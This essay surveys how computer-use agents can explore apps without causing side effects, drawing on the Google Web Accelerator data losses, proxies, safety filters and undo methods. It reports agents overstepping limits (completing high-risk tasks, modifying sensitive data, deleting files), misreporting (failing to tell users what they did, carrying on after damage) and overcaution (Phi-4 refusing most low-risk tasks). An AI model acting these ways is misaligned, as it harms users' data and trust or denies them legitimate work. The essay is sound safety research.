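On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program to speed up browsing. It fetched the pages linked from the current page before the user clicked any of the links. Search engines' crawlers normally can't get past a login page, but this program ran on the user's own computer and could follow links inside accounts the user had signed in to.

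By the next day, a few users of Backpack, an online organiser made by the software company 37signals, had reported that their pages had disappeared. Jason Fried (2005) explained in *Google Web Accelerator*, a post on the company's blog, that the program was in effect clicking every link, including "delete this". When a person clicked that link, a script displayed a box asking them to confirm. The Accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the script never ran.

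Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that some 37signals customers had lost whole accounts, and that a programmer in Britain kept getting signed out of his email, apparently because the Accelerator followed the sign-out link each time he signed in. One commenter on Fried's post wrote that the program had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another described systems in which opening a record locked it to everyone else, so a program that opened every record would lock them all. Nobody appears to have counted how many people lost data.

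Google had tried to prevent this. The Accelerator skipped encrypted pages, and Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, told Hicks that it also ignored links with a question mark in the address, which she expected links that deleted things to have. This rule evidently missed the deletion links at 37signals. Mayer suggested that some sites were not following the standard. Fried conceded that deletion should use buttons, but argued that Google had to allow for the many sites that didn't. David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known web programmer, added in the comments that developers had long assumed crawlers couldn't reach pages behind a login, and so considered an exception reasonable there.

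The sites were at fault under the standard. But Google's program had changed who could follow those links, and the people who lost data had written neither the sites nor the program.

Fried told Hicks that 37signals blocked the Accelerator within 30 minutes of identifying the cause. His post recommended refusing any request labelled "prefetch". That October, Andrews warned WordPress developers in a message titled *Google Web Accelerator* that a new version no longer labelled its requests, which made the block useless. Google discontinued the program in 2008.

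The Accelerator is the clearest early case of software exploring a logged-in account on someone's behalf, although it did so to save time, not to learn. It didn't read the labels on links, whereas a computer-use agent can read "delete this" and would normally see the confirmation box after clicking. But the agent can also press "Yes" in that box, and it can press buttons that send POST requests. An agent that copies a link's address and opens it directly would skip the box, as the Accelerator did.

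### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

The simplest way to ask for read-only exploration is an instruction such as "look around, but don't change anything". The agent can follow it only if it knows which controls change something, and it is often exploring to find that out. An obedient agent could still press the calendar's paper plane button, thinking it harmless.

A permission works even when the agent is wrong about what a button does. If the calendar's server doesn't allow an account to delete events, pressing "Clear" in that account can't delete them. The permission also protects the data from an agent that ignores its instructions or follows malicious ones hidden in a web page. It is hard to find a permission that blocks every harmful change and still leaves the agent something to learn.

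### Viewer roles, read-only tokens and offline copies

Many shared applications let an administrator give an account a viewer role, which can see the data but not edit it. This is usually the easiest restriction to set up, and the provider's server enforces it. But many apps hide the controls that a viewer can't use. An agent exploring the calendar as a viewer might never see "Invite" or "Clear", so its app notes would contain no warning about them for an agent that later works in an editor's account. Apps that grey out these controls instead are better for exploration, because the agent can at least read their names.

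A viewer role also tends to protect only the shared data. The account may still be able to post comments, request access, change its own settings and send read receipts.

A read-only access token is a code that a program gives a service instead of a password, and the service accepts it only for reading. A developer could use one to export the calendar's events and membership list for an agent to study. The token doesn't restrict an agent that operates the screen, because that agent works through a signed-in browser or app with all the account owner's permissions. The exported data also doesn't show what the paper plane icon does. For email, IMAP's EXAMINE command similarly opens a whole mailbox as read-only, so even fetching messages doesn't mark them as read.

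An agent can also study an offline copy, such as a set of saved web pages. Its actions there can't reach the provider's server, but most controls won't work, and the copy includes only the screens that someone saved. Disconnecting a phone from the internet is less reliable because many apps queue unsent messages and changes. Calendar invitations created offline, for example, might go out as soon as the phone reconnects.

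None of these methods stops an agent from copying personal data into its screenshots and notes.

### Blocking write requests with a proxy

A proxy is a program that passes requests between a device and the internet. A developer can set one up to allow only GET requests. Unlike a viewer role, this leaves every control on the screen, so the agent can open the invitation form, read it and press "Send" without inviting anyone.

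However, some GET requests change data, so the method of a request does not always indicate its effect. This kind of proxy would have let through every deletion that the Web Accelerator caused at 37signals. *CWE-650*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake of assuming that data is safe once POST, PUT and DELETE are blocked.

Many POST requests only read data. A GET request puts its search terms in the URL, where they can run into length limits and end up in server logs, so developers often send complex searches by POST. Any program between the browser and the server then has to assume that the request changes something (InfoQ, 2026). A strict proxy will therefore block harmless searches, and the agent may conclude that the search box is broken.

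Displaying a page can require HTTP methods other than GET. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers also send POST requests, and scripts that run as pages load cause them to send a few requests with other methods, such as PUT and DELETE. Five less common methods make up under 1.5% of the crawlers' requests, but blocking some of them can prevent an application from displaying properly.

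Other problems depend on how the application communicates:

- Signing in usually requires a POST, so someone has to sign in before turning on the block.
- Some chat and editing apps open one lasting connection with a GET request and then send every message and change through it, where a filter based on methods won't notice them.
- A proxy has to decrypt traffic to see the methods, and many phone apps refuse to connect through one that does.

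A recent addition to the standard could solve the problem with searches. In June 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defined a method that can carry a long search in the body of the request, as POST does, but is safe, as GET is. A proxy could let QUERY through and still block POST. This will help only with applications whose programmers adopt QUERY, and, as with GET, they have to make sure that it is safe in practice. Until then, the developer can list the POST addresses that only read data, so that the proxy allows them. For the nine colleagues' calendar, the employer could ask the programmers who built it for this list, but an outsider exploring a commercial app would have to work it out by observation.

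### What the agent learns from a blocked press

Some applications update the screen before the server confirms a change, so an agent can see what a button does even when the change is blocked. If the calendar works this way, pressing "Clear" will make the week look empty while the events remain on the server, and the agent can write a correct note. If the calendar waits for confirmation, the agent will see an error or nothing at all, and may wrongly note that "Clear" doesn't work.

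The proxy can reduce such mistakes by saving each request it blocks and showing it to the agent. An agent that saw a blocked request to an address ending in "/schedule/email-all" would learn what the paper plane does without sending any email. Vague addresses and coded contents would make some blocked requests hard to interpret.

The next table compares the methods on a web version of the calendar. It assumes that emailing, inviting, clearing and changing the time zone all use POST, and that the calendar doesn't show viewers anything they can't use.

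| Control | Instruction to look only | Viewer account | Proxy that allows only GET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell icon | The agent may press it by mistake and turn off reminders | A press turns off reminders | A press turns off reminders, because the browser stores this setting |
| Paper-plane icon | The agent may press it by mistake and email eight people | The agent doesn't see it | A press sends no email |
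| "Invite" | The agent can open the form, but should not press "Send" | The agent doesn't see it | The form opens, but "Send" invites nobody |
| "Clear" | The agent may press it by mistake and delete the week | The agent doesn't see it | The events remain on the server |
| Settings gear | The agent can read the whole page | The page opens without the time-zone switch | The page opens, but the team's time zone stays the same |

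The proxy does best here, but it would not have stopped "Clear" from deleting the week's events if the programmers had built it as a plain link. None of the permissions protects the bell's setting.

Instructions can help prevent side effects that these permissions do not block. An agent with viewer access can still trigger a read receipt, and an app may use a request that the proxy allows to report that the agent viewed a story. A developer can tell the agent not to open unread messages, stories or links in emails, which it can usually recognise before opening.

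## Choosing which controls to leave alone

A permission limits what pressing a control can do, while a filter checks each press beforehand and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Filters range from a short list of words to a model trained to predict consequences. Almost all published tests of filters use either agents that have been given tasks or actions that people have labelled. These tests measure how well a filter recognises a consequential action, but not how much damage it would prevent during exploration.

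### Word lists and rules

The simplest filter skips any control whose label contains a listed word, such as "delete", "send" or "pay". In the nine colleagues' calendar, it would block "Send" on the invitation form. It would allow the paper-plane icon, which has no text, and "Clear", which isn't on the list. The developer could add "clear", but the filter would then also block harmless buttons that empty search boxes in other apps.

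The phone agent in *AutoDroid* (2023) combines a list of this kind with a language model's judgement. The model judges whether the next action could change the user's data or the server's state in a way that needs confirmation, and the program also looks for phrases such as "warning" on the screen. If an action seems risky, the agent asks the user first. These checks apply while the agent is carrying out a user's task. Before that, AutoDroid explores each app by clicking buttons at random, and the paper describes no such check for this stage. The paper's main example is a calendar app with a command that deletes all events, which the random explorer could press without asking the user.

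Rules can also refer to types of screen. A developer might forbid all presses on payment pages, which would cover a vaguely labelled button such as "Continue". The explorer that Han and colleagues built instead favours controls that are likely to open new screens, and tries only two from a group that lead to similar ones, such as a list of videos. This is meant to save time, but it should also reduce the effect on recommendations. It wouldn't protect the calendar from "Clear", which needs only one press.

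*InfraMind* (2025) is unusual because it filters actions during exploration. The system learns to operate software for managing data centres, where pressing the wrong control can cut the power to equipment. It keeps a blacklist of dangerous controls, compares each control on the screen with pictures of them, and skips any that look similar. This works on icons without text, but somebody has to know in advance which controls are dangerous. The safety features were evaluated with only one example, in which the system asked for confirmation before deleting a server, so it is unknown how often the filter catches dangerous controls.

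### Apple's study of what actions affect

A model can consider the whole screen instead of a single label, but it needs some definition of a consequential action. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) provides one, developed at Apple and the University of Washington. Twelve experts revised a draft in four workshops, and the result has ten categories divided into 35 narrower ones. The last column below shows how accurately GPT-4 classified actions using screenshots, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

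| Category | Example from the shared calendar | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What the user intends | "Invite" is for communicating with someone | 47% |
| Impact on the interface | The settings gear opens a new page | 55% |
| Impact on the user | The bell stops this person's reminders | 45% |
| Impact on other users | The paper plane emails eight people | 86% |
| Reversibility | One press changes the time zone back | 55% |
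| What remains after reversal | A withdrawn invitation is still in the recipient's inbox | 87% |
| Effect of repetition | A second press on the paper plane sends a second email | 80% |
| Dependence on circumstances | "Clear" does nothing in an empty week | 50% |
| Whether the user can verify the result | The calendar doesn't show that the emails went out | Not tested |
| When the impact occurs | A wrong time zone affects meetings for months | Not tested |

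The workshops changed the treatment of reversibility more than any other part of the draft, which had considered only how many steps it takes to undo an action. The experts pointed out that timing also matters, since some messaging apps let people retract a message for only a couple of minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. The study leaves out passive effects, such as changes to recommendations.

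The researchers then needed examples, because existing collections of phone tasks consist mostly of browsing and searching. Annotators rated only 7.8% of a sample from one collection, and 1.9% from another, as having at least moderate impact. So 15 participants operated virtual iPhones, using test accounts for most apps, and recorded 250 actions that they thought could have significant consequences. Annotators gave each recording one of three levels:

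- **Minimal:** an agent could do this without asking.
- **Moderate:** the annotator would want to confirm it first.
- **Significant:** the annotator would want to do it personally.

After the researchers removed incomplete recordings, 209 remained. Of these, 27% were minimal, 49% moderate and 24% significant.

### How accurately models judged impact

The best of five models, GPT-4 with the setup described above, chose the right level 58.4% of the time. Answering "moderate" every time would have been right about 49% of the time. Without the categories, examples and reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy was 25.8%. The models often overestimated impact. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as "significant".

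The accuracy figures for individual categories are harder to interpret, because most of that test data came from the older collections. When most actions are browsing, a model can probably score well on "impact on other users" by usually answering that there is none. No model exceeded 67.1% accuracy on reversibility, which matters a great deal to an exploring agent.

These models are now old, but the ones that Zheng and colleagues tested on *WebGuard* in 2025 also did poorly. Leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly classified fewer than 60% of website actions as "safe", "low" or "high" risk, and caught fewer than 60% of the "high" ones. Training a small open model on labelled examples raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of "high" actions it caught from 20% to 76%. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% catch rate unacceptable for financial or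 legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would still get through.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

An agent can recognise a danger when someone asks about it and still overlook it while working. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 250 tasks on emulated Android phones, 100 low-risk and 150 high-risk. In one pair, the agent has to share a photo, which is harmless in the low-risk version and shows credit card details in the high-risk one. A good agent shares the harmless photo but refuses or asks for consent when the photo shows card details.

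No agent in the main comparison refused more than 70% of the high-risk everyday tasks, though GPT-5 had the best balance between caution and usefulness. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the risky content separately and asked about it, it detected 92% of the risks, but as an agent it handled only 36% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a smaller gap, 92% against 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had none. A prompt that made GPT-4o write down safety concerns before choosing an action raised its refusals of high-risk tasks from 6% to 36% and barely affected its success on low-risk ones. These results are a good reason to have an explorer assess whether each press is safe, as a separate question, before making it.

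Newer models still completed many of the high-risk tasks. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 250 tasks, including 50 in which a message or post contains malicious instructions. The published scores imply that GPT-5.1 completed about 37% of the high-risk tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 46%. Lee, Jin and Lee later tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 everyday tasks from the benchmark. It scored 75.7% on a measure that combines safety in high-risk tasks with success in low-risk ones, and 71.3% when it had notes from its own exploration. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that exploring first made the agent more careful.

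Many of these tasks test whether an agent notices dangerous content, such as a card number in a photo. An exploring agent may also not know what a button does, so it could do worse on them.

### A second model as checker

A developer can have a second model, with no task of its own to complete, look at the screen and the proposed action and decide whether the action should go ahead. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of unsafe actions in this role, and 77% of the actions it flagged were unsafe. DeAction, a system built to check agents' actions, caught 21% of unsafe actions, and 82% of the actions it flagged were unsafe.

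Some checkers are almost useless because they flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. *HINTBench* (2026) tested ready-made checkers on complete recordings of agents' work that involved no attacks. Three general safety models flagged between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe recordings. Two models designed for agents flagged 91% to 96% of the unsafe recordings, but also 86% to 93% of the safe ones. The general models would give an exploring agent almost no protection, and the models designed for agents would let it press very few controls.

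### Predicting the next screen

SeerGuard first screens the user's instruction for obviously harmful requests. Then, before each action, a small model predicts in words what the next screen would show, then labels the action safe or unsafe and gives a reason. If the label is "unsafe", the agent stops. The table shows SeerGuard's effect on *MobileSafetyBench*, calculated from the combined scores that Yu and colleagues published.

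| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 37% | 1% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 46% | 0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 26% | 69% |

The checker prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but also more than a quarter of the useful ones. At about 1.7 seconds per action, it would add only about 14 minutes to an exploration of 500 presses.

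On yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would contain, SeerGuard's model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), which describes a similar system for desktop software, reports that prediction helps most when an action opens a menu, dialog or side pane. This helps an exploring agent because those actions are usually harmless and reveal more controls.

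However, a model could correctly predict that the calendar will look the same after the agent presses the paper plane icon, and therefore classify the press as safe. *SafePred* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having a model also predict long-term consequences, and checking them against a list of policies. The model would still need to recognize that the icon sends email. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions can mislead an agent, and recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations.

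The developer also has to decide how early a filter should block an action. One of SeerGuard's training examples labels a press on Amazon's checkout button as unsafe, although the button only opens the payment page. A filter that learned this would keep an explorer from seeing that page. In an example from *MobileGrail* (2026), an agent may inspect invoices but not pay them, so the filter should let it open an invoice and block only "Pay". This later block suits exploration better because the agent can read everything up to the final press.

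Confirmation dialogs complicate this. In another *MobileGrail* example, "Unlink" opens a dialog, and only the next press disconnects the device. An explorer could learn a lot by opening that dialog and cancelling, but it can't be sure the dialog exists until it has pressed "Unlink".

### Handing the decision to a person

Zheng and colleagues propose a filter for the agent's actions. When the filter flags one, the agent pauses and the user can approve, reject or change it. Users choose whether the agent pauses for "low" actions too or only for "high" ones. *InfraMind* has a similar pop-up that lets the operator take over completely.

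These designs work best when the person knows what the agent is supposed to achieve. Exploration often has no such goal, so it is more useful for the agent to ask what a control does. Any of the nine colleagues could explain the paper plane icon in a few seconds, and the agent could record the answer in its app notes without pressing the icon. If the agent explores overnight, it could skip controls it is unsure about and leave a list of them for the morning. Asking works much less well if nobody available knows the application, and someone who has to answer dozens of questions may start approving everything.

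### Exploring in order to find sensitive screens

Agents need to learn when to hand over, and their developers need examples of screens where they should. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026), in *GUI agent*, describe an explorer from Huawei that looks for such screens deliberately. It starts from one demonstrated task and works in rounds:

1. A language model writes new requests that a user might make, with the steps it expects and a label for each screen that says whether it is sensitive.
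2. The program discards requests that closely resemble earlier ones. It stops asking for more when few new ones appear.
3. A separate phone agent, M3A, carries out the remaining requests on an Android emulator.
4. The language model trains on the results, with rewards for new requests, new steps and sensitive screens.

Nayak and colleagues ran three rounds. The model ran short of new requests after 160 in the first round, 100 in the second and 70 in the third, and a growing share of the screens were not sensitive. The team interprets this as a sign that fewer sensitive requests were left to find. It could also mean that the model was reaching the limit of what it could generate while the app still had sensitive screens. The team acknowledges that the filter for similar requests can also discard useful ones, and gives the example of turning notifications on and turning them off.

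The experiment measured how new the requests were. It didn't test whether the sensitivity labels were correct, or whether an agent trained on the results would hand over control at the right time. It also found sensitive screens by carrying out the requests, and according to the paper, M3A modified sensitive data along the way. M3A completed nearly 80% of the high-risk everyday tasks in *MobileSafetyBench*, so it is not a cautious choice for this work. The method could produce useful training data on an emulator, but in a real person's account it would lead the agent to seek out the actions that a filter is supposed to prevent.

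### Judging a control before knowing what it does

All of these filters need information about what a control does to determine whether pressing it is safe, but the agent is exploring because it lacks that information. People face the same difficulty. The annotators for *WebGuard* had to press some controls before they could label them. Participants in the Apple study often couldn't tell whether an action was possible until they reached its last step, so the researchers let them explore before recording. *InfraMind* describes a commercial data-centre program whose icons even human operators find hard to interpret without pressing them.

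One reply is that labels and conventions are usually enough to decide which controls to leave alone. A filter can skip "Delete account" without exact information about what it does, and most controls in well-known apps behave as they do elsewhere. The evidence partly supports this. Zheng and colleagues' trained model was given only the page and the proposed action, and it caught 76% of the "high" actions. Some of its errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as "high" rather than missing information about what a control does.

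Labels and conventions are enough to sort most controls, but they don't guarantee that the rest are safe, and they are least reliable for the controls that exploration is most useful for. "Clear" usually empties the search box, so a filter that relies on convention will approve pressing it even in an app where it deletes the week's entries. Programs that companies write for their own staff probably have more such exceptions than popular apps.

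An agent can reduce the problem by pressing the clearly harmless controls first. In a calendar app, for example, it could open the settings and read any activity log before deciding whether to press a paper plane icon. If it is still unsure, it has to choose between pressing a control that may be dangerous and never learning what the control does.

### How far a filter lowers the risk

If a share p of presses are consequential, a filter that catches a share r of those lowers p to p × (1 - r). For example, if p is 1%, a filter that catches 90% of consequential presses lowers it to 0.1%. The chance of at least one consequential press then falls from 33% to about 4% over 40 presses, and from 99% to about 39% over 500.

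| Share of consequential presses caught | 40 presses | 500 presses | 2,156 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 48% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *OSGuard*) | 19% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 76% (the trained model in *WebGuard*) | 9% | 70% | 99% |
| 90% | 4% | 39% | 88% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 5% | 19% |

The two measured catch rates come from tests without exploration, so those rows are only a rough guide. They suggest that a filter with those catch rates is worthwhile for a short exploration but not enough for a long one in a real account. Reducing the risk to 5% over 500 presses requires a filter that misses only one consequential press in 100.

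The table also assumes that the filter's misses are independent, but a filter that approves the paper plane icon once will probably approve it every time. Two filters that each catch 90% would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but a word list and a language model might both approve a control labeled "Clear".

### The cost of false alarms

A filter that blocks every action is safe, but it keeps the agent from learning anything. An agent built on Microsoft's Phi-4 came close to this in *MobileSafetyBench*. It refused 73% of the low-risk tasks, compared with 67% of the high-risk ones, and completed only 3% of the low-risk tasks.

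Even a fairly accurate filter will raise mostly false alarms when consequential controls are rare. Suppose that five of 500 proposed presses are consequential, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 29 alarms, of which about 25 are false. A person could manage to review that many, but if the filter blocks the presses instead, the agent could miss up to 25 harmless functions.

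Some false alarms hide much more of an application than others. Blocking a harmless button deep in a menu loses one function, but blocking the button that creates a project in an empty copy of GitLab would hide most of the site. A developer can review the blocked controls that seem to lead to many others and allow the harmless ones by name.

The agent should also record in its app notes which controls it left alone and why. Otherwise, a later agent may find no note about "Clear" and press it to see what happens. If the notes describe "Clear" as untested and possibly destructive, the later agent can ask its user before pressing it.

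## Undoing exploratory actions inside the application

Even a good filter lets some consequential presses through, so it matters whether the agent can reverse them. Exploring agents constantly retrace their steps because they have to return to a screen to try its next control. Most of their methods for doing this restore the screen but don't undo changes to the data.

### Going back and undoing

A back button shows the previous screen, while an undo command is meant to restore earlier data, such as a deleted paragraph. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) describe an agent for ordinary web tasks that treats temporary and persistent state differently. Temporary state includes the scroll position and the boxes ticked on an unsubmitted form. Persistent state includes cookies and everything on the server. Moving to another page resets only the temporary state.

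Going back can also lose data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. An exploring agent that closes a tab in someone's own browser could therefore destroy a half-written message.

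Undo commands don't reverse every action in a program. Many programs keep a list of recent edits to the open document and step back through it, but that list doesn't include emails sent from the same program. Gmail's "Undo send" works only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending each message.

### What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible if later actions can return the application to its earlier state with acceptable effort. In symbols, let a(s) be the state that results from action a in state s. Then a is reversible in s if there are later actions b₁ to bₖ such that bₖ(…b₁(a(s))…) = s, and their total effort is within a set limit.

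Whether an action can be undone depends on the application's state as well as the control. Pressing "Clear" in an empty week of the nine colleagues' calendar changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse. In a full week, somebody could retype all 14 events. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if no remedy exists or if the remedy is prohibitively expensive, so the effort of retyping matters. Retyping would probably not restore everything either, because a screenshot of the week shows titles and times but may not show descriptions or who had accepted.

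Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. There is a full record of the earlier state.
2. The agent already has permission to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

When the third condition fails, the agent can at best compensate for the action. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipient then has two messages, which is better than one misleading message but doesn't restore the earlier state.

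Reversibility is hard to judge even with documentation. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi later rated 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the original classification, and 67 were stricter. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders would see the effect and who could carry out the recovery. An exploring agent faces the same questions without knowing what a control does or whether another control reverses it.

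*POLAR* (2026) uses a program to look for a sequence of inverse actions before an agent acts, and gives any external side effect a reversibility score of zero. This rule is sensible for tools that somebody has already annotated, but the buttons in an unfamiliar calendar application have no such annotations.

Wrongly believing that an action is reversible can also cause harm. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete information. The agents went ahead more readily when they could undo the action. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of those runs. These agents were doing assigned tasks, but an exploring agent that overestimates its ability to undo things might also act more readily.

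### An invitation sent and withdrawn

Agents also misjudge recovery because different application states can produce the same screen. An agent can therefore return to an earlier screen without restoring the earlier state. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that backtracks when an approach fails, models each state as a unique page configuration. Under that model, a matching page means a full recovery.

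Suppose an agent exploring the shared calendar invites an outside contractor, then tries to put things right.

| Moment | Main screen | Data on the server | The contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invitation | The usual week | Nine members | Knows nothing about the calendar |
| After "Send" and a return to the main screen | The usual week | Ten members | Has an email and can open the calendar |
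| After the agent removes the contractor and returns | The usual week | Nine members, and perhaps two new log entries | Still has the email, and may have read the week's events |

The main screen is the same in all three rows. An agent that compares screenshots, as TAG-Nav does, would conclude in the second row that it had recovered, even though the contractor could still read everything. An agent that checks the membership list would not conclude this until the third row.

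Removing the contractor may be difficult. Some applications let any member invite people but allow only an administrator to remove them, which violates Waghmare and Sufi's second condition. An agent that is new to the calendar also doesn't know, when it presses "Send", whether there is a removal button or where it is. Removing the contractor might also send them a second email.

### How one explorer finds its way back

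The explorer that Han and colleagues built for phone apps has an unusually thorough recovery procedure:

1. After each action, it tries to return to the parent screen, the one it acted from.
2. If it lands somewhere unexpected, it records that move as a new connection on its map of the app.
3. It then replays a known route from the app's first screen to the screen it wanted.
4. If the map contains no such route, it restarts the app.

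The procedure checks screen state, counting two screens as the same if a model judges them visually equivalent and their lists of controls overlap enough. The overlap is the number of controls that appear on both screens divided by the number that appear on either. The check is deliberately tolerant because a feed that refreshes its recommendations would otherwise look like a new screen every time. Like TAG-Nav's check, it would miss the emails sent by the calendar's paper plane icon.

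Across 20 popular apps, the design mapped an average of 148 distinct screens in 600 steps, compared with 54 for the best of four rivals. The explorers differed in other ways too, so the recovery procedure may account for only part of the gap.

The program's recovery steps can add side effects, however. Replaying a route repeats every action on it, so a route that passes through "Send" sends another invitation. Restarting an app clears the screen but not the data on the server. If the program lands on an unexpected screen, an earlier press may have changed something, such as the account's login status, but the program records the result only as information about the app's map. Han and colleagues used test accounts on controlled devices and warn that wrong actions can change an app's state in unintended ways.

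Dihan and colleagues take more account of data. Their agent marks a press as potentially destructive if it targets a button, unless the label suggests something harmless such as "search". After a marked press, it checks the requests the browser sent. If any used POST or another method meant for changes, the agent treats every earlier state as unreachable and restarts its search from the current page. The request check confirmed only about 37% of the marked presses.

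To return to an earlier page, the agent rehearses the route in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy before taking the next step. If a page doesn't match, it gives up and leaves the original tab as it was. But both tabs use the same account, so the rehearsal could change data if the request check misses a harmful action. For example, a link that deletes something through a GET request would pass the check, and the rehearsal could follow it again.

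On 155 tasks on privately hosted websites, adding the rules for destructive actions and a faster way of returning to pages left the success rate at 51.6%. A better method of choosing actions raised it to 58.7%, and the rehearsals raised it to 60.0%, which is two more tasks. The researchers didn't measure how much unwanted change the agent avoided.

An explicit restore command may help more. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an agent with such a command restored protected data in 4 of 6 trials. Two agents built on the same model but without the command did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5 trials. There were few trials, and in each one somebody had specified what the agent should preserve, whereas an exploring agent would need to preserve everything in the account.

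### Robots that learn to reset

The idea that an explorer should be able to go back comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) noted that the usual exploration methods assume every state is reachable from every other, whereas most physical systems would break before anyone had explored them properly. It defined safety in terms of being able to return. Finding the best way to explore under that restriction is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper therefore offered a faster method that is guaranteed safe but may explore less efficiently, and tested it on a problem about exploring Martian terrain.

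In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to learn two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One attempted the task and the other reset the robot to its starting state. Before each action, the program estimated how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If resetting earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program cancelled the action and switched to the reset policy.

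In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced outside resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the robot needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many outside resets. But a robot could learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it had been in that state or a similar one. An agent in the shared calendar would therefore have to empty at least one week before it could learn to avoid doing so.

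The program could read the simulation's true state to check whether a reset had worked. A real robot would have to rely on its sensors, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it has left no trace if it can't distinguish the final state from the starting one. This is a reasonable standard for a robot whose cameras show everything that matters, but not for an agent that sees only the calendar's screen.

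A later approach estimates reversibility from the order of events. If one situation comes before another but never after it, the step between them is probably irreversible. An explorer that saw full weeks become empty, but never the reverse, could learn to leave "Clear" alone, though it would have no such clue about the paper plane icon.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, describe a similar flaw in robotics. An object that has fallen out of reach lies still, so successive observations are identical, and a program that relies on their order can't distinguish being stuck from being at rest. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method looks only a fixed distance ahead and applies one threshold to every situation. The paper proposes a running estimate based on experience and an explicit rollback.

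Shaik and Venkataraman also tested robots that never receive an outside reset. As the targets for a simulated arm moved closer to the table's edge, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. The share was zero when the experimenters reset the simulation between attempts, and also when there were no resets but a shelf within the arm's reach caught whatever fell. In a simpler navigation test, *Leave no Trace*, *Learning to Undo* and several other methods all became trapped more often as the trap grew. Apps differ from tabletops in many ways, but even a skilled reset policy is useless in either when an action cannot be reversed.

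### Touching only the agent's own objects

An agent can avoid much of this trouble by experimenting only on things it made. In a calendar, it might create an event called "Agent test 0412", move it to another day, rename it and delete it. It would learn to create, edit and delete events without touching a colleague's. A distinctive name helps it find the right event to delete.

The agent can even use this method to learn what "Clear" does. It goes to an empty week several years ahead, creates one event there and presses the button. The event disappears, and every other week is intact. This is safe only because "Clear" affects just the week on display. If it deleted the whole calendar, the agent would have deleted the team's events too. The method limits the damage only when a control affects nothing but the objects the agent chose, and the agent may not know that beforehand.

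Creating and deleting an object can also leave traces elsewhere:

- **Notifications.** The calendar may tell eight people about the new event and tell them again when it disappears.
- **Logs.** An activity log may keep both entries under the account owner's name.
- **Quotas and counters.** Deleted files often count towards a storage limit until someone empties the bin, and a deleted invoice can leave a gap in the numbering.

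Waghmare and Sufi found that deleting a newly created table in SQLite, a database program built into many apps, normally restored the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, the deletion left an empty internal table behind.

In Waghmare and Sufi's more worrying result, an agent created a table and another person then added a row to it. Deleting the table erased that row and returned the database to its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would miss the loss. The same thing could happen in a calendar if a colleague wrote a real agenda in the agent's "Agent test 0412" event. Waghmare and Sufi avoided the loss with a guard that postponed the deletion if the table had changed in the meantime, and an exploring agent could make the same check before it deletes its own event.

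### How often people could repair the damage

The best figures on recoverability are for files and come from ordinary use of coding agents, not exploration. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Where the outcome was clear, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss). People are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

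An agent has to notice a change before it can undo it, but in 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

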